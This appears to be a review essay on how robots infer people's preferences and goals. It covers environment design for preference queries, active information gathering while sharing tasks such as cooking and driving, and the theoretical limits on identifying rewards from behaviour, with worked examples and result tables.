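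Both methods depend on knowing the task reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that when the reward is also unknown, many combinations of reward and rule produce the same behaviour. A robot can avoid the problem by treating as forbidden anything it has never seen an expert do, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that such a robot may perform very badly on new tasks.

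### Moving the object instead of the robot

A person can also vary the scene themselves to correct the robot. Dragging the robot's arm is an ambiguous correction, so Ngui and colleagues propose that the robot replay the same motion while the person moves objects until they find the motion acceptable. In an extended-reality headset, the robot is virtual, so it can't break anything, and the person can also swap an empty cup for a full one.

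Suppose the features are the robot's nearness to the laptop, its nearness to the table edge and the length of its path. A drag that changes the robot's path might change these features by (−2, −1, 1), which could mean that the person dislikes the robot being near the laptop, dislikes it being near the edge or likes long paths. Moving the laptop instead changes them by (−2, 0, 0), so of the three features, only nearness to the laptop can explain the edit. But moving the laptop also changes its distance to everything else on the table. Somebody who objects to the laptop being beside a cup might make the same edit as somebody who objects to the robot passing over the laptop.

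An edit shows what matters but not how much. The researchers suggest that the person could stop at the exact point where the motion becomes acceptable. This would show how the preference trades off against other costs, but they leave it to future work.

Their learning method, FERRET, trains a neural network on traces, which are series of states that run from clearly objectionable to acceptable. The network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. They compared three designs with FERL, the older method on which FERRET builds. FERL's network takes the robot's state and the objects' positions as input. The first design, a relational model, takes the gripper's position relative to each object and scores the objects one by one. The other two are graph models that learn these relations from the geometry, including relations between objects.

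The robot had to avoid the laptop in all three scenarios. In the second, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, and in the third, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

| Scenario | Feedback | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone | Dragging the robot | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded, one with more data |
| Laptop alone | Moving the laptop | Found only small areas above the laptop | Succeeded | Marked too wide an area |
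| Laptop beside a cup | Dragging the robot | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Laptop beside a cup | Moving the laptop | Failed | Succeeded | Marked too wide an area |
| Open or closed cup | Dragging the robot, plus traces marked "no preference" | Treated both cups alike | Weaker than the graph models | Almost no error with the closed cup |

The second scenario gives the clearest support for scene edits, because the relational model failed with drags and succeeded with edits. The other models' results show that an informative edit isn't enough if the network doesn't receive, or doesn't learn, the right relations. The third scenario did not test scene edits. The robot learned about the cup from drags made while it carried an open one and from an equal number of "no preference" traces made while it carried a closed one.

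No model did best throughout. The researchers made both the edits and the drags themselves. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. It is not yet known whether people would move only the object they care about. If they also tidied the table as they went, the ambiguity would return.

### Designing a scene and a question together

The robot can also invent the scene and ask only for a judgement. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, show the person two paths for a robot in an imagined environment and ask which they prefer. (The name stands for counterfactual reasoning and environment design.) The method chooses the environment e and the paths A and B by solving

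max over e of max over (A, B) of [H(w) − average H(w | answer)].

H is the entropy, which measures the robot's uncertainty about the weights w. The bracket is therefore how much of that uncertainty the robot expects the answer to remove.

In the tray example, suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be someone who avoids the laptop, with weights (−1, −2, 0), or someone who avoids the cup, with weights (−1, 0, −2). The robot then has one bit of uncertainty. In layout 1, both kinds of person would answer every question in the same way, so the expected gain is zero. In layout 2, with β = 1, the expected gain is 0.66 bits from asking about the shortest and longest routes, 0.50 bits from the shortest and middle routes, and zero from the middle and longest. CRED would choose layout 2 and ask about the shortest and longest routes.

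There are too many possible weights and environments for the program to check every combination. Instead, it samples sets of weights from its current probability distribution, keeps a varied selection and plans the best path for each set. It then computes the expected gain for every pair of these paths. An outer search repeats this in different environments, using the results so far to choose which environment to try next. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation required as a limitation.

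The tests of CRED used a simulated moon lander with adjustable wind, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot choosing among streets with different surfaces. Each test had ten simulated users. Accuracy was measured as the correlation between the true and learned rewards, which can be high even if the overall scale of the learned weights is wrong. CRED reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the table.

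One rival method picked the most informative pair from a fixed set of random paths. Another planned a path from the robot's average belief and added random variations. Neither changed the environment, and the second stopped improving at about 0.6. When the researchers removed CRED's environment design or its sampling of different weights, it learned more slowly or ended with lower accuracy. Replacing the designed environments with random ones also reduced accuracy. CRED led except on the streets, where random paths in random environments did as well or better. Those paths did not have to reach the goal, so they covered more combinations of features.

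Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives the medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random paths in random environments | Average belief with random variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

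CRED's lead in accuracy was statistically significant except against random paths in the table task. The study shows that people find CRED's questions easier, which simulations could not have tested. However, the researchers assigned the participants' preferences, which were to avoid passing over electronics in one task and to avoid asphalt in the other. The results therefore don't show how well CRED recovers people's own preferences, which may be vaguer. The study also didn't test CRED without environment design, so only the simulations show how much the design contributed.

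### What each method asks of the person

Repeated inverse reinforcement learning requires the most from the person, who has to notice each poor action and show a better one. The robot also learns only by making mistakes, which may be acceptable when the mistake is taking a slow route but not when it is spilling coffee on a laptop. However, a demonstration can reveal a lot. In the 100-square room designed for it, a single demonstration answers 99 yes-or-no questions.

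Choosing between two paths takes a few seconds and breaks nothing, but each choice reveals at most one bit. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, so CRED needs a short list of known features to learn much from six questions. Editing the scene takes more effort, and the system must be able to replay the motion around the moved objects, but the person can point to something the robot's questions did not cover.

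The methods also differ in how much the answers depend on imagination. Someone who compares arrows on a screen may underestimate the effort of a long walk, which they would feel if they did the job. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments for demonstrations, which rely less on imagination but require somebody to perform the task in each new environment. A robot could combine the methods by using imagined scenes to determine most of the weights, then checking the result against the person's behaviour in everyday tasks.

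### Preferences that hold only in some contexts

All these methods assume that the lasting preference stays the same across tasks and scenes. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier version of CRED, and their tests in new environments rely on it. The assumption would fail if, for example, a person cared about the laptop only when there were open drinks on the tray.

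Suppose this person's weights for length, laptop and cup are (−1, −2, 0) with drinks on the tray and (−1, 0, 0) with an empty one. The robot watches them in layout 2 with drinks and in layout 3 without. Layout 2 gives w_length − w_laptop = 1 and w_cup = 0, as before. Layout 3 now gives w_length + 2w_laptop = −1. A robot that ignores the drinks and solves these equations gets a weight of about −0.67 for the laptop and +0.33 for length, so it wrongly concludes that the person prefers longer routes. The robot can't detect the error from the fit, because the three equations have three unknowns and can be solved exactly.

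The rank test still works if the robot gives each context its own weights, but two contexts then have six unknown weights instead of three. The robot has to watch the person in each layout both with and without drinks. If the drinks and the layout always change together, the robot can't tell which of them changed the person's behaviour.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce the number of unknowns by separating two quantities that a single weight combines. In their example, a person always values safety over speed, and the heat of the stove changes only how much the distance from it matters for safety. Behaviour reveals only the product of that importance and the weight on safety, since halving one and doubling the other would leave every choice unchanged. The researchers therefore ask about the distance separately, by showing the person two situations and asking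 in which one the robot better respects the distance to the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person answers that they are equal.

In simulations, this approach needed a tenth as many preference questions as the rival methods to reach the same accuracy, after every method had been given 100 preparatory questions for each feature that depended on context. Twelve people then taught the system their own preferences about how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. They rated the result higher as the number of answers grew, but the improvement levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Six of the twelve had broadly the same preference about the distance from a person, and the other six described five different ones. A robot that started from the most common preference would therefore have started with the wrong rule for half of these participants.

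A person can also state a preference in words, and a robot can store it with the circumstances in which it applies. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use language models to turn remarks into rules tied to the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present. If the remark leaves out the circumstances, the system fills them in from what its camera shows. In a home kitchen, the robot stayed an average of 2.01 metres from people when asked to keep its distance, up from 1.42 metres.

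That result shows that the robot can follow a rule, but not that it applies the rule in the right situations. If somebody asks for more space in a dimly lit kitchen, they may want it in every kitchen, in every dimly lit room, or everywhere. The request fits all three, just as several weights can fit one layout. The robot can tell them apart by checking what the person wants in a bright kitchen and in a dim hallway. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that their system may fail if a model misses a person or detects one who isn't there, because the robot would then apply the wrong rules.

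## Using the robot's own actions to separate goals

A robot that shares a task with a person changes that person's environment every time it acts. If it fetches the flour, the person no longer has to and moves on to whatever is left. The robot can therefore choose its actions partly to create situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. This doesn't require rearranging the room, and unlike a layout fixed in advance, the robot's actions can respond to what the person has already done.

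### Probing a driver

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to cars in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. Their autonomous car has to find out whether another driver is attentive or distracted. Attentiveness is not a goal, but the car can infer it in the same way. On an open road, both kinds of driver stay in their lane at a steady speed, so the car learns little by watching. Instead, it edges towards the other driver's lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may carry on.

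The car plans such moves by maximising, over the next few moments, the total of

H(b_now) − H(b_next) + λ × (reward for driving well).

Here b is the car's belief about the driver, H is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much driving well counts compared with learning. The car predicts the driver's reactions using one reward function for attentive drivers and another for distracted ones, who give less weight to avoiding collisions. It assumes the driver knows the car's next few moves in advance and responds optimally.

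Eight people tested the method in a simple driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, while either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. To find out which, the robot car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a junction. In all three situations, it identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only passively observed. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, because its reward included avoiding a crash.

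*Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) applied the idea to robots that people steer. Its method moves the robot to states where the user's next input should be informative, and balances this against progress towards the goal. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to crowds, using a robot that moves among tens of people and estimates their personalities from how they react. In simulation, this reduced the error by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9% compared with only watching people. The two measures may not be on the same scale, but if certainty grows much faster than accuracy, a robot may act too soon on a wrong estimate.

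### Critical decision points

Ghose and colleagues look for the situations themselves. They call a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would take different next actions there. To find such states, the robot needs a list of candidate goals and a "policy bank" for each, which is a set of plausible ways to pursue that goal. One cook gets out all the ingredients first, while another fetches them as needed. The robot averages over the n policies in a goal's bank:

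π̄_g(a | s, h) = (1/n) × [π₁(a | s, h) + … + π_n(a | s, h)].

This is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s, after the history of actions h. When the robot sees the person take action a, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b_new(g) ∝ π̄_g(a | s, h) × b_old(g).

Suppose the person is equally likely to be making pancakes or muffins. If mixing is 90% likely under both recipes, seeing it leaves the belief at 50%, because

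0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Once the batter is ready, pouring it into a pan is 80% likely for pancakes and 10% likely for muffins. If the person does this, the probability of pancakes rises to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

If they do something else, it falls to about 18%.

The robot can compare such states before the person acts. Its measure of disagreement is

M(s, h) = sum of D(π̄_g, π̄_g′) over all pairs of goals g and g′,

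where D is a distance between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold. One possible D is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. If we count pouring into the pan as one action and everything else as another, the disagreement is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. In the mixing state it is zero, provided that the remaining 10% is also the same under both recipes. The robot averages over each goal's policies before comparing goals, so a state doesn't count if only the routines for the same dish differ there.

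The measure ignores what the robot already believes. With 30 recipes there are 435 pairs, and a state can score highly for separating soups from salads even when the robot has already ruled out both. Ghose and colleagues regard this as a strength, arguing that a robot that follows its current uncertainty, like the car in the driving study, can waste time on states that won't reveal the goal. An exact calculation of the expected information that CRED estimates would avoid this fault, because it ignores goals that have been ruled out. In the pancake example it gives 0.40 bits for the pouring state and zero for the mixing state. But a robot with thousands of possible action sequences has to approximate the calculation, and a poor early guess may then mislead it.

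### Planning towards an informative choice

The robot still has to get the person to a critical decision point without neglecting the task. It uses receding-horizon planning, which means that it looks a few moves ahead, takes one step and plans again:

1. It lists the actions it could take now.
2. For each one, it simulates the person's reply using the policies for the goal it thinks most likely, then its own next action, and so on to a fixed depth.
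3. It scores each simulated future for task progress and for informativeness.
4. It takes the first action of the best future, observes the person's real reply, updates its belief and starts again.

In the cooking version, task progress is scored by generality, which is how often actions occur across the policy bank. Fetching a spoon is useful for many recipes, while pouring a particular ingredient into a particular container suits only a few. Actions can't be repeated, so as the robot works through the general ones, the person is left with the specific ones. If the ingredients fit both a salad and a stew, the robot finishes gathering them and puts nothing in the bowl or the pan. When the person then adds kale to one of them, the robot knows which dish to help with.

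With the pancakes and muffins, the robot could mix the batter or, once it is mixed, pour it. Mixing helps with either dish and brings the person straight to the choice that shows which one they want. Pouring would take that choice away from the person, and would spoil the muffins if the robot guessed wrong.

The published formula adds a weighted generality score to a weighted informativeness score and selects the action with the lowest total. Taken literally, this would make the robot avoid general and informative actions, but the paper's explanation makes clear that Ghose and colleagues intend the opposite. They compute informativeness with cosine similarity, which is low when two beliefs differ, and this may explain the sign of that score. Anyone reusing the method should check the signs of both scores.

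### Acting in time

An informative choice is useful only if the robot can create it before the person has passed the point where they would choose. *Active Goal Recognition Design*, by Gall, Ruml and Keren, gives the example of a toddler running towards a sand pit and a dangerous slide that lie in the same direction. If her caregiver steps into the middle of the path, she has to turn left or right, and the caregiver can see where she is going while there is still time to stop her.

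Their planner alternates the observer's moves with the person's, so it considers only changes that the observer can make in time. In the airport hall, a robot that needs two moves to reach the passenger's path can't block the first square, but it may still block a later one. The planner measures delay by the fraction of the person's plan that is complete when their goal becomes clear, rather than by worst-case distinctiveness. Suppose the robot can tell after three steps whether somebody is making a three-step snack or a twelve-step stew. It then has nine steps left to help with the stew but none to help with the snack. Making the goal clear after one step would reduce the fraction from 1 to 0.33 for the snack and from 0.25 to 0.08 for the stew. If the robot can do only one of these, it should make the snack clear earlier.

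Gall and colleagues keep the rule that the best route to each goal must not get longer, but a person who doesn't always find the best remaining route can still be delayed. Their exact method is also too slow for large problems, because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

### Cooking with a robot

Ghose and colleagues tested their planner on 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. In simulation, a cook who made no mistakes took turns with the robot and always went first. The researchers trained a neural network on 300,000 action sequences to estimate the recipe from the actions so far. It was right for 84% of the sequences it had not seen. The robot looked four moves ahead and considered only the five most likely actions at each move, which gives at most 625 possible futures.

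They compared the planner with three others: an adaptation of the information-gathering method from the driving study, an earlier version of their own method that ignores past actions, and Bayesian Delegation, which updates its belief and helps with the most likely recipe but doesn't try to draw out informative actions. The table shows how many extra steps the cook and the robot took between them. An average recipe needs 18.7 steps, and a robot that did everything wrong would roughly double that.

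| Method | Extra steps in simulation (average) | Extra steps, real robot, smoothie | Extra steps, real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gathering | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The simulation covered all 30 recipes in three trials. With the full method, the robot typically first guessed the recipe correctly in the first third of the task and made its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than with the other methods. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers adapted the other methods. Bayesian Delegation was designed for people and robots acting at the same time, and in this test it looked only two moves ahead.

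In tests where the planner used only its generality score, the robot predicted the recipe well but took many unnecessary steps. With only the informativeness score, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the recipe poorly. In this kitchen, the robot seems to get much of its information from doing the shared steps first, and less from the score meant to make it seek information.

The real-robot columns come from one run of each method on each recipe, using a robot arm, artificial ingredients and one of the researchers, who said aloud what they were doing. The runs show that the planner works with a real arm and camera, but not how someone unfamiliar with it would respond. Even the best parfait run went slightly wrong, because the robot mistook the parfait for a similar recipe and fetched strawberries and blueberries.

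### Hide-and-seek

The second test was a game in which the person wanted to keep their plan secret. They steered a small wheeled robot, the hider, along one of several routes while an autonomous seeker tried to catch it. The seeker often couldn't see the hider, so it had no full history to work with. Instead, it calculated in advance which squares of the map were critical decision points. It then chose moves that minimised

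(λ₁ × distance to the hider + λ₂ × hider's distance to the nearest critical decision point) / b(g),

where g is the strategy it assumes the hider is following. Dividing by b(g) raises the cost of futures that depend on an unlikely strategy.

The seeker learned to show itself, which made the hider swerve towards a critical decision point, and then to drop out of view. The hider returned to its original plan, and its next turn revealed where it was going.

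The simulations used four maps, each with six to eight hiding strategies, and ran 20 games per experiment. On every map, the seeker caught the hider sooner than a seeker that explored at random or one that tried to get closer. With real robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps over 30 games, 24 fewer than the seeker that tried to get closer and 39 fewer than the random one. A researcher again played the human, following strategies from the seeker's own list.

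Time to capture measures goal inference only indirectly. A seeker that explores at random would be slow even if it knew the hider's strategy, so the chasing seeker is the fairer comparison. That seeker did badly partly because it kept coming into view, and each time the hider's evasive move spoiled the seeker's estimate.

### When the person changes their mind

Both tests assume that the person's goal stays fixed, but goals can change. On a building site, a sudden rainstorm may send a mason indoors to put up drywall, and the site may be too noisy for the mason to tell the robot about the change. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such cases in *I've Changed My Mind*. The 2026 study returned to fixed goals.

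The robot checks whether any recipe in its policy bank could explain the actions it has seen. Suppose the person fetches berries, switches on the blender and then puts yogurt in a glass. If no recipe fits all three actions, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then drops the least general past actions until the rest fit a recipe, so it might discard the blender but keep the berries, which can go into a parfait. Several shortened histories may be plausible, so the robot keeps up to three and plans for all of them together.

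This planner uses a simpler score, the number of remaining goals that each action would help with. The robot prefers actions with high counts, such as fetching yogurt, and leaves the person with actions that help only a few goals, which the researchers call differentiating actions. Unlike the 2026 formula, this one has consistent signs, since it subtracts the counts from a cost that the robot minimises.

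The simulation covered all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, three times each. One simulated cook never changed goals, one changed once without making mistakes, and one changed once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. The main comparison method, Recursive Bayesian, is passive and allows for changes of goal but uses only recent actions. After a change, the new method identified the correct recipe sooner and was correct more often, even when the cook made mistakes.

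When the cook never changed goals, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task, so steering the person showed no clear advantage over a good passive method on that measure. After a change of goal, the new method both steers the person and keeps useful parts of the history, while the passive method does neither, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

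Ghose and colleagues also ran one demonstration with a real robot, in which a researcher switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The recursive Bayesian method didn't identify the new goal until the final step.

A change of goal stays hidden while the old and new recipes share steps. A slip can also look like a change, for example if somebody making a salad picks up the chocolate by accident. To recognise a change, the robot must also still have the new goal on its list.

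### When help removes the informative choice

A robot that does more of the task may see fewer of the person's decisions. The planner with the generality score tries to avoid this by leaving specific actions to the person. *AvE* (2020) instead proposes a robot that doesn't infer the goal, but tries to increase the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can still bring about. Such a robot has a reason not to pour the batter, since that would leave the person with fewer possible dishes. The person still makes the informative choice, although the robot doesn't try to make it happen sooner.

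Leaving a choice to the person doesn't guarantee that they will make it. In the cooking experiments, neither side could wait, so once the shared steps had run out, the person had to take a step that revealed their goal. A real cook could wait to see what the robot does. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) found similar behaviour with a robot that helped towards all the likely goals at once. Some users who liked this help changed their strategy and gave only enough input to guide the robot to the right goal.

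The robot can also reduce the evidence it gets about a person's goal by displaying its estimate of that goal. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, had 25 people online and 10 in person guide a robot arm to an object. In half of the trials, the robot displayed the probability it gave to each object being the goal. People provided significantly less input when they could see these probabilities, and they tended to let the robot carry on if it was right.

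Hoegerman and colleagues suggest that the robot should treat this silence as evidence. In their model, the person's cost for a push on the joystick is

−(distance gained towards the goal) + b(goal) × (size of the push).

b(goal) is the probability on display, and without a display it is replaced by 1. People who can see that the robot already favours their goal therefore have less reason to push.

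Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the person wanting the fork and 20% to the spoon. The person either lets go of the joystick, which has a cost of 0, or pushes it one unit straight towards the object they want. Without a display, the push has a cost of −1 + 1 = 0, so letting go is equally likely whichever object they want, and the robot learns nothing from it. With the display, a push has a cost of −0.2 for somebody who wants the fork and −0.8 for somebody who wants the spoon. At β = 3, somebody who wants the fork lets go about 35% of the time, and somebody who wants the spoon about 8%. When the robot sees the person let go, its belief in the fork rises from 80% to about 94%.

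In a second study with people, a robot that displayed its belief and used this rule performed better than robots that did only one of these. The reasoning depends on the person having read the display. If someone let go of the joystick to answer the phone, the robot would take that as agreement.

### What probing costs the person

In the cooking simulation, steering added 0.70 steps to an 18.7-step recipe, or about 4%, while the information-gathering method added about 38%. These figures don't measure whether either method would annoy a real cook. They also count every step as equally long and exclude the robot's planning time, which was two to five seconds per action in the 2025 version.

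Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether drivers accept being probed, and that people might not always react positively. Ji and colleagues see a trade-off between gathering information and the comfort of the people around the robot, so they made their robot less aggressive. People may also dislike a robot's actions even when those actions save them time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, one user finished faster with the robot's constant help, but often steered against it and preferred another system.

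It may be simpler for the robot to ask the person what they are making. Ghose and colleagues argue that speech is sometimes impractical and that a short answer can leave a lot open. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want it with milk or water, or which toppings they want. The researchers expect future robots to use speech to narrow down the goals and the person's actions to work out the details. They haven't yet compared their planner with a robot that asks one well-chosen question, which could well be less trouble in an ordinary kitchen.

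### Choices that the robot has influenced

A robot's actions can influence what a person chooses, just as having to reach further for the biscuits can. In the handover experiments in *Visual Proactivity* (2026), the robot's visual cues guided people's decisions towards its intended action without speech.

Suppose the robot offers a red mug and a blue mug, and people take the colour they prefer 80% of the time. If the robot lights up the red mug, people who prefer red take it 95% of the time, and people who prefer blue take the red mug 60% of the time. If both preferences are equally likely at the start, a person who takes the lit red mug prefers red with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. A robot that ignored the light's effect would estimate 80%. If the person takes the blue mug despite the light, the probability that they prefer blue is about 89%.

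To make this correction, the robot needs to know how people respond to its actions. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) extended his assistance method to learn how users' behaviour changes when they get help, and used the result in planning. The robot should also record what it did just before each choice, for the same reason it should record the layout with each walk.

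No such correction works if the robot's actions change the person's goal. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car probes them. In the kitchen, a robot that sets out a glass may give somebody the idea of making a parfait. The method for detecting changes of goal would then correctly identify the parfait as the goal, but it couldn't determine whether the person would have wanted one without the glass. The cooking experiments can't show how often this happens, because the program or a researcher set the goal. To find out, researchers could ask people privately what they plan to make, then compare how often they make something else with a robot that steers them and with one that only watches.

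## Ambiguities that no environment removes

A robot that could rebuild a person's room at will, set them any task and watch them for years would still be uncertain about what they want. Some of the remaining ambiguities are harmless because they never affect what the robot should do. Others can lead it to do the opposite of what the person wants, and resolving them requires a different kind of evidence.

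### Units and background rewards

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. They prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number and adding the same constant to every state's reward gives an equivalent one.

The proof uses the condition for an optimal policy, (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0. Multiplying R by a positive number multiplies the left side by the same number, so it can't change the sign. For the constant, let c be a list that gives every state the same reward, and let

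v = (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹c.

The inverse matrix equals I + (I − γP_π)⁻¹γP_π, so v is the sum of two terms. The first is P_πc − P_ac, which is zero because each row of P_π and P_a adds up to 1, so both products equal c. The second term is γv, again because P_πc = c. So v = γv, and since γ is less than 1, v is zero. The constant therefore adds nothing to any of the inequalities.

No other differences stay hidden if the agent is optimal and the experimenter can impose any environment. Amin and Singh shift and rescale each reward function to run from 0 to 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when their rescaled versions are identical.

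A robot that serves one person doesn't need the missing units, since rescaling never changes which outcome that person prefers. But if two people disagree about whether to open a window, watching each of them separately doesn't show who cares more. A task with a known reward would give them a common scale only if that reward matters equally to both.

Complete indifference also fits any behaviour, as the zero reward did. Amin and Singh therefore don't require an algorithm to recognise it. An indifferent agent may act exactly like one with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes overlook a real goal. The robot can safely assume that the person wants something, since an indifferent person loses nothing if the robot is wrong. The Boltzmann model, however, rules out indifference if the person clearly favours one path, because someone with no preferences would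 take every path equally often.

The result about constants assumes that rewards continue forever. Many household tasks end when the person finishes them, and adding a constant to the reward can then change which behaviour is best. Suppose a person can walk to a desk in 4 steps or in 6, and the task ends when they arrive. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the desk adds 10. Without discounting, the shorter route totals 6 and the longer one 4. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises these totals to 14 and 16, which makes the longer route better.

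The constant matters here because the time after arrival counts as zero. If the person also received 2 for each moment after arriving, both routes would gain the same amount over any fixed period. Behaviour in a task that ends can therefore show how much the person values doing the task compared with having finished it. A robot that adds a constant to all its rewards for convenience may conclude that someone who wants to finish cooking would rather carry on.

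### Things the person can't influence

Like the cook's liking for sunny days, a person's enjoyment of daylight for its own sake doesn't show in their behaviour. To see why, let their reward be u + g(d), where u depends on where they are and what they do, and g(d) is what they get from the current daylight, d. The value of an action a is then

Q(a) = U(a) + G(d),

where U(a) is the discounted total of u if they take that action, and

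G(d) = g(daylight now) + γ × expected g(next step) + γ² × expected g(the step after) + …

Daylight changes in the same way whatever the person does, so G(d) is the same for every action and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, as the value of the laptop in the far corner did. Suppose washing up is worth 2 to a cook and sitting down is worth 1. At β = 1, the cook washes up about 73% of the time, whether daylight adds 5 to both values or takes 5 away.

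Rolland and colleagues prove that watching more people doesn't help, even if the variable behaves differently in each of their environments. In a kitchen further north, G(d) would fall sooner on winter afternoons, but equally for every action. The result also applies to customer demand in a shop or to share prices, if the people observed can't affect them.

The robot can still learn how daylight changes the value of particular actions. If somebody reads by the window when it is light and on the sofa when it is dark, their choices show that daylight makes the window seat more attractive. The robot only fails to learn the part of the reward that is the same for every action.

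This doesn't contradict Amin and Singh's result, because their experimenter could make anything depend on the agent's actions, including the daylight. An experimenter can't do that in a real room, although a lamp does make the brightness depend on the person's actions. Somebody who switches on a lamp while resting, when they don't need it to see, gives evidence that they like a bright room.

As long as neither the person nor the robot can change the daylight, the robot doesn't need to know how much the person values it. If the robot can open the blinds or decide which room the person works in, it does need to know, and the simplest solution is to ask them.

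### What the person cannot do

A person who always takes the near cup may prefer it, or may be unable to reach the far one. A robot should leave the cups alone in the first case, but perhaps fetch the far cup in the second.

More observations can make a person's preference harder to judge. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either cup, and equally likely to be able or unable to reach the far one. A person who can reach both takes their preferred cup 90% of the time. After seeing them take the near cup once, the robot puts the probability that they prefer it at 63%. After ten times in a row, that probability falls to 57%, because somebody who could reach both would probably have taken the far cup at least once. The robot is now 85% sure that the person can't reach the far cup, so their choices give it almost no evidence about which cup they prefer.

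Moving both cups within reach would reveal the preference. But a person can't reach some outcomes however the robot arranges the room. If somebody can't climb stairs and the house has no lift, moving the furniture won't show whether they would like to sit upstairs. In the model, being unable to do something leads to the same behaviour as disliking it enough never to do it.

Tran and colleagues warn about the same problem in research on travel, where a flexible reward function can absorb the effect of unavailable options. For example, somebody whose shift ends after the last bus may appear to dislike buses. A model that makes this mistake can still predict further trips accurately, since the person still won't take the bus. Tran and colleagues recommend keeping the feasible actions separate from the reward, and say that interventions or data with known true parameters are needed to test whether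 a method has recovered either one.

The evidence concerns travellers, but the same reasoning applies to reaching. A robot could estimate how far the person can reach by watching what they do when they plainly want something, such as a ringing phone. It could also offer to fetch either cup, so that the choice no longer depends on the person's reach. However, someone who dislikes being helped may refuse the cup they want.

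### Goals and mistakes

Most of the methods so far assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot can learn without this assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. Even a robot that had learned the policy perfectly would have to work out which part of it came from the goal and which from the planner.

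The table applies their argument to a person who walks from the door to the desk every morning. All four explanations predict the same walk, but the right kind of help depends on which one is true.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| To be at the desk | They take the best action | Keeping the route clear |
| To stay away from the desk | They take the worst action for their goal | Keeping them away from the desk |
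| To take exactly these steps, for their own sake | They never look beyond the next step | Leaving the route as it is |
| Nothing | They would walk this way whatever they wanted | Nothing in particular |

Every reward function fits the observed policy, because we can define a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. Changing the environment doesn't help, since we can define the planner to produce whatever the person does in each environment. For example, someone who always chooses the worst action for their goal will behave in every environment like someone with the opposite goal who always chooses the best action for it.

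The Boltzmann model would have the same problem if β could be negative. In the tray example, a person with weights (−1, −2, 0) and β = 1 makes each choice with the same probability as a person with weights (1, 2, 0) and β = −1. The second person likes long walks and likes passing laptops, but usually chooses what they like least. Researchers rule this person out by assuming β is positive.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to help the robot choose between these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A short addition to the program for the simplest pair that fits can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then use that policy to build the explanation in the third or fourth row. Those explanations are therefore nearly as short as the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the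 planner, as in the second row, also adds very little length.

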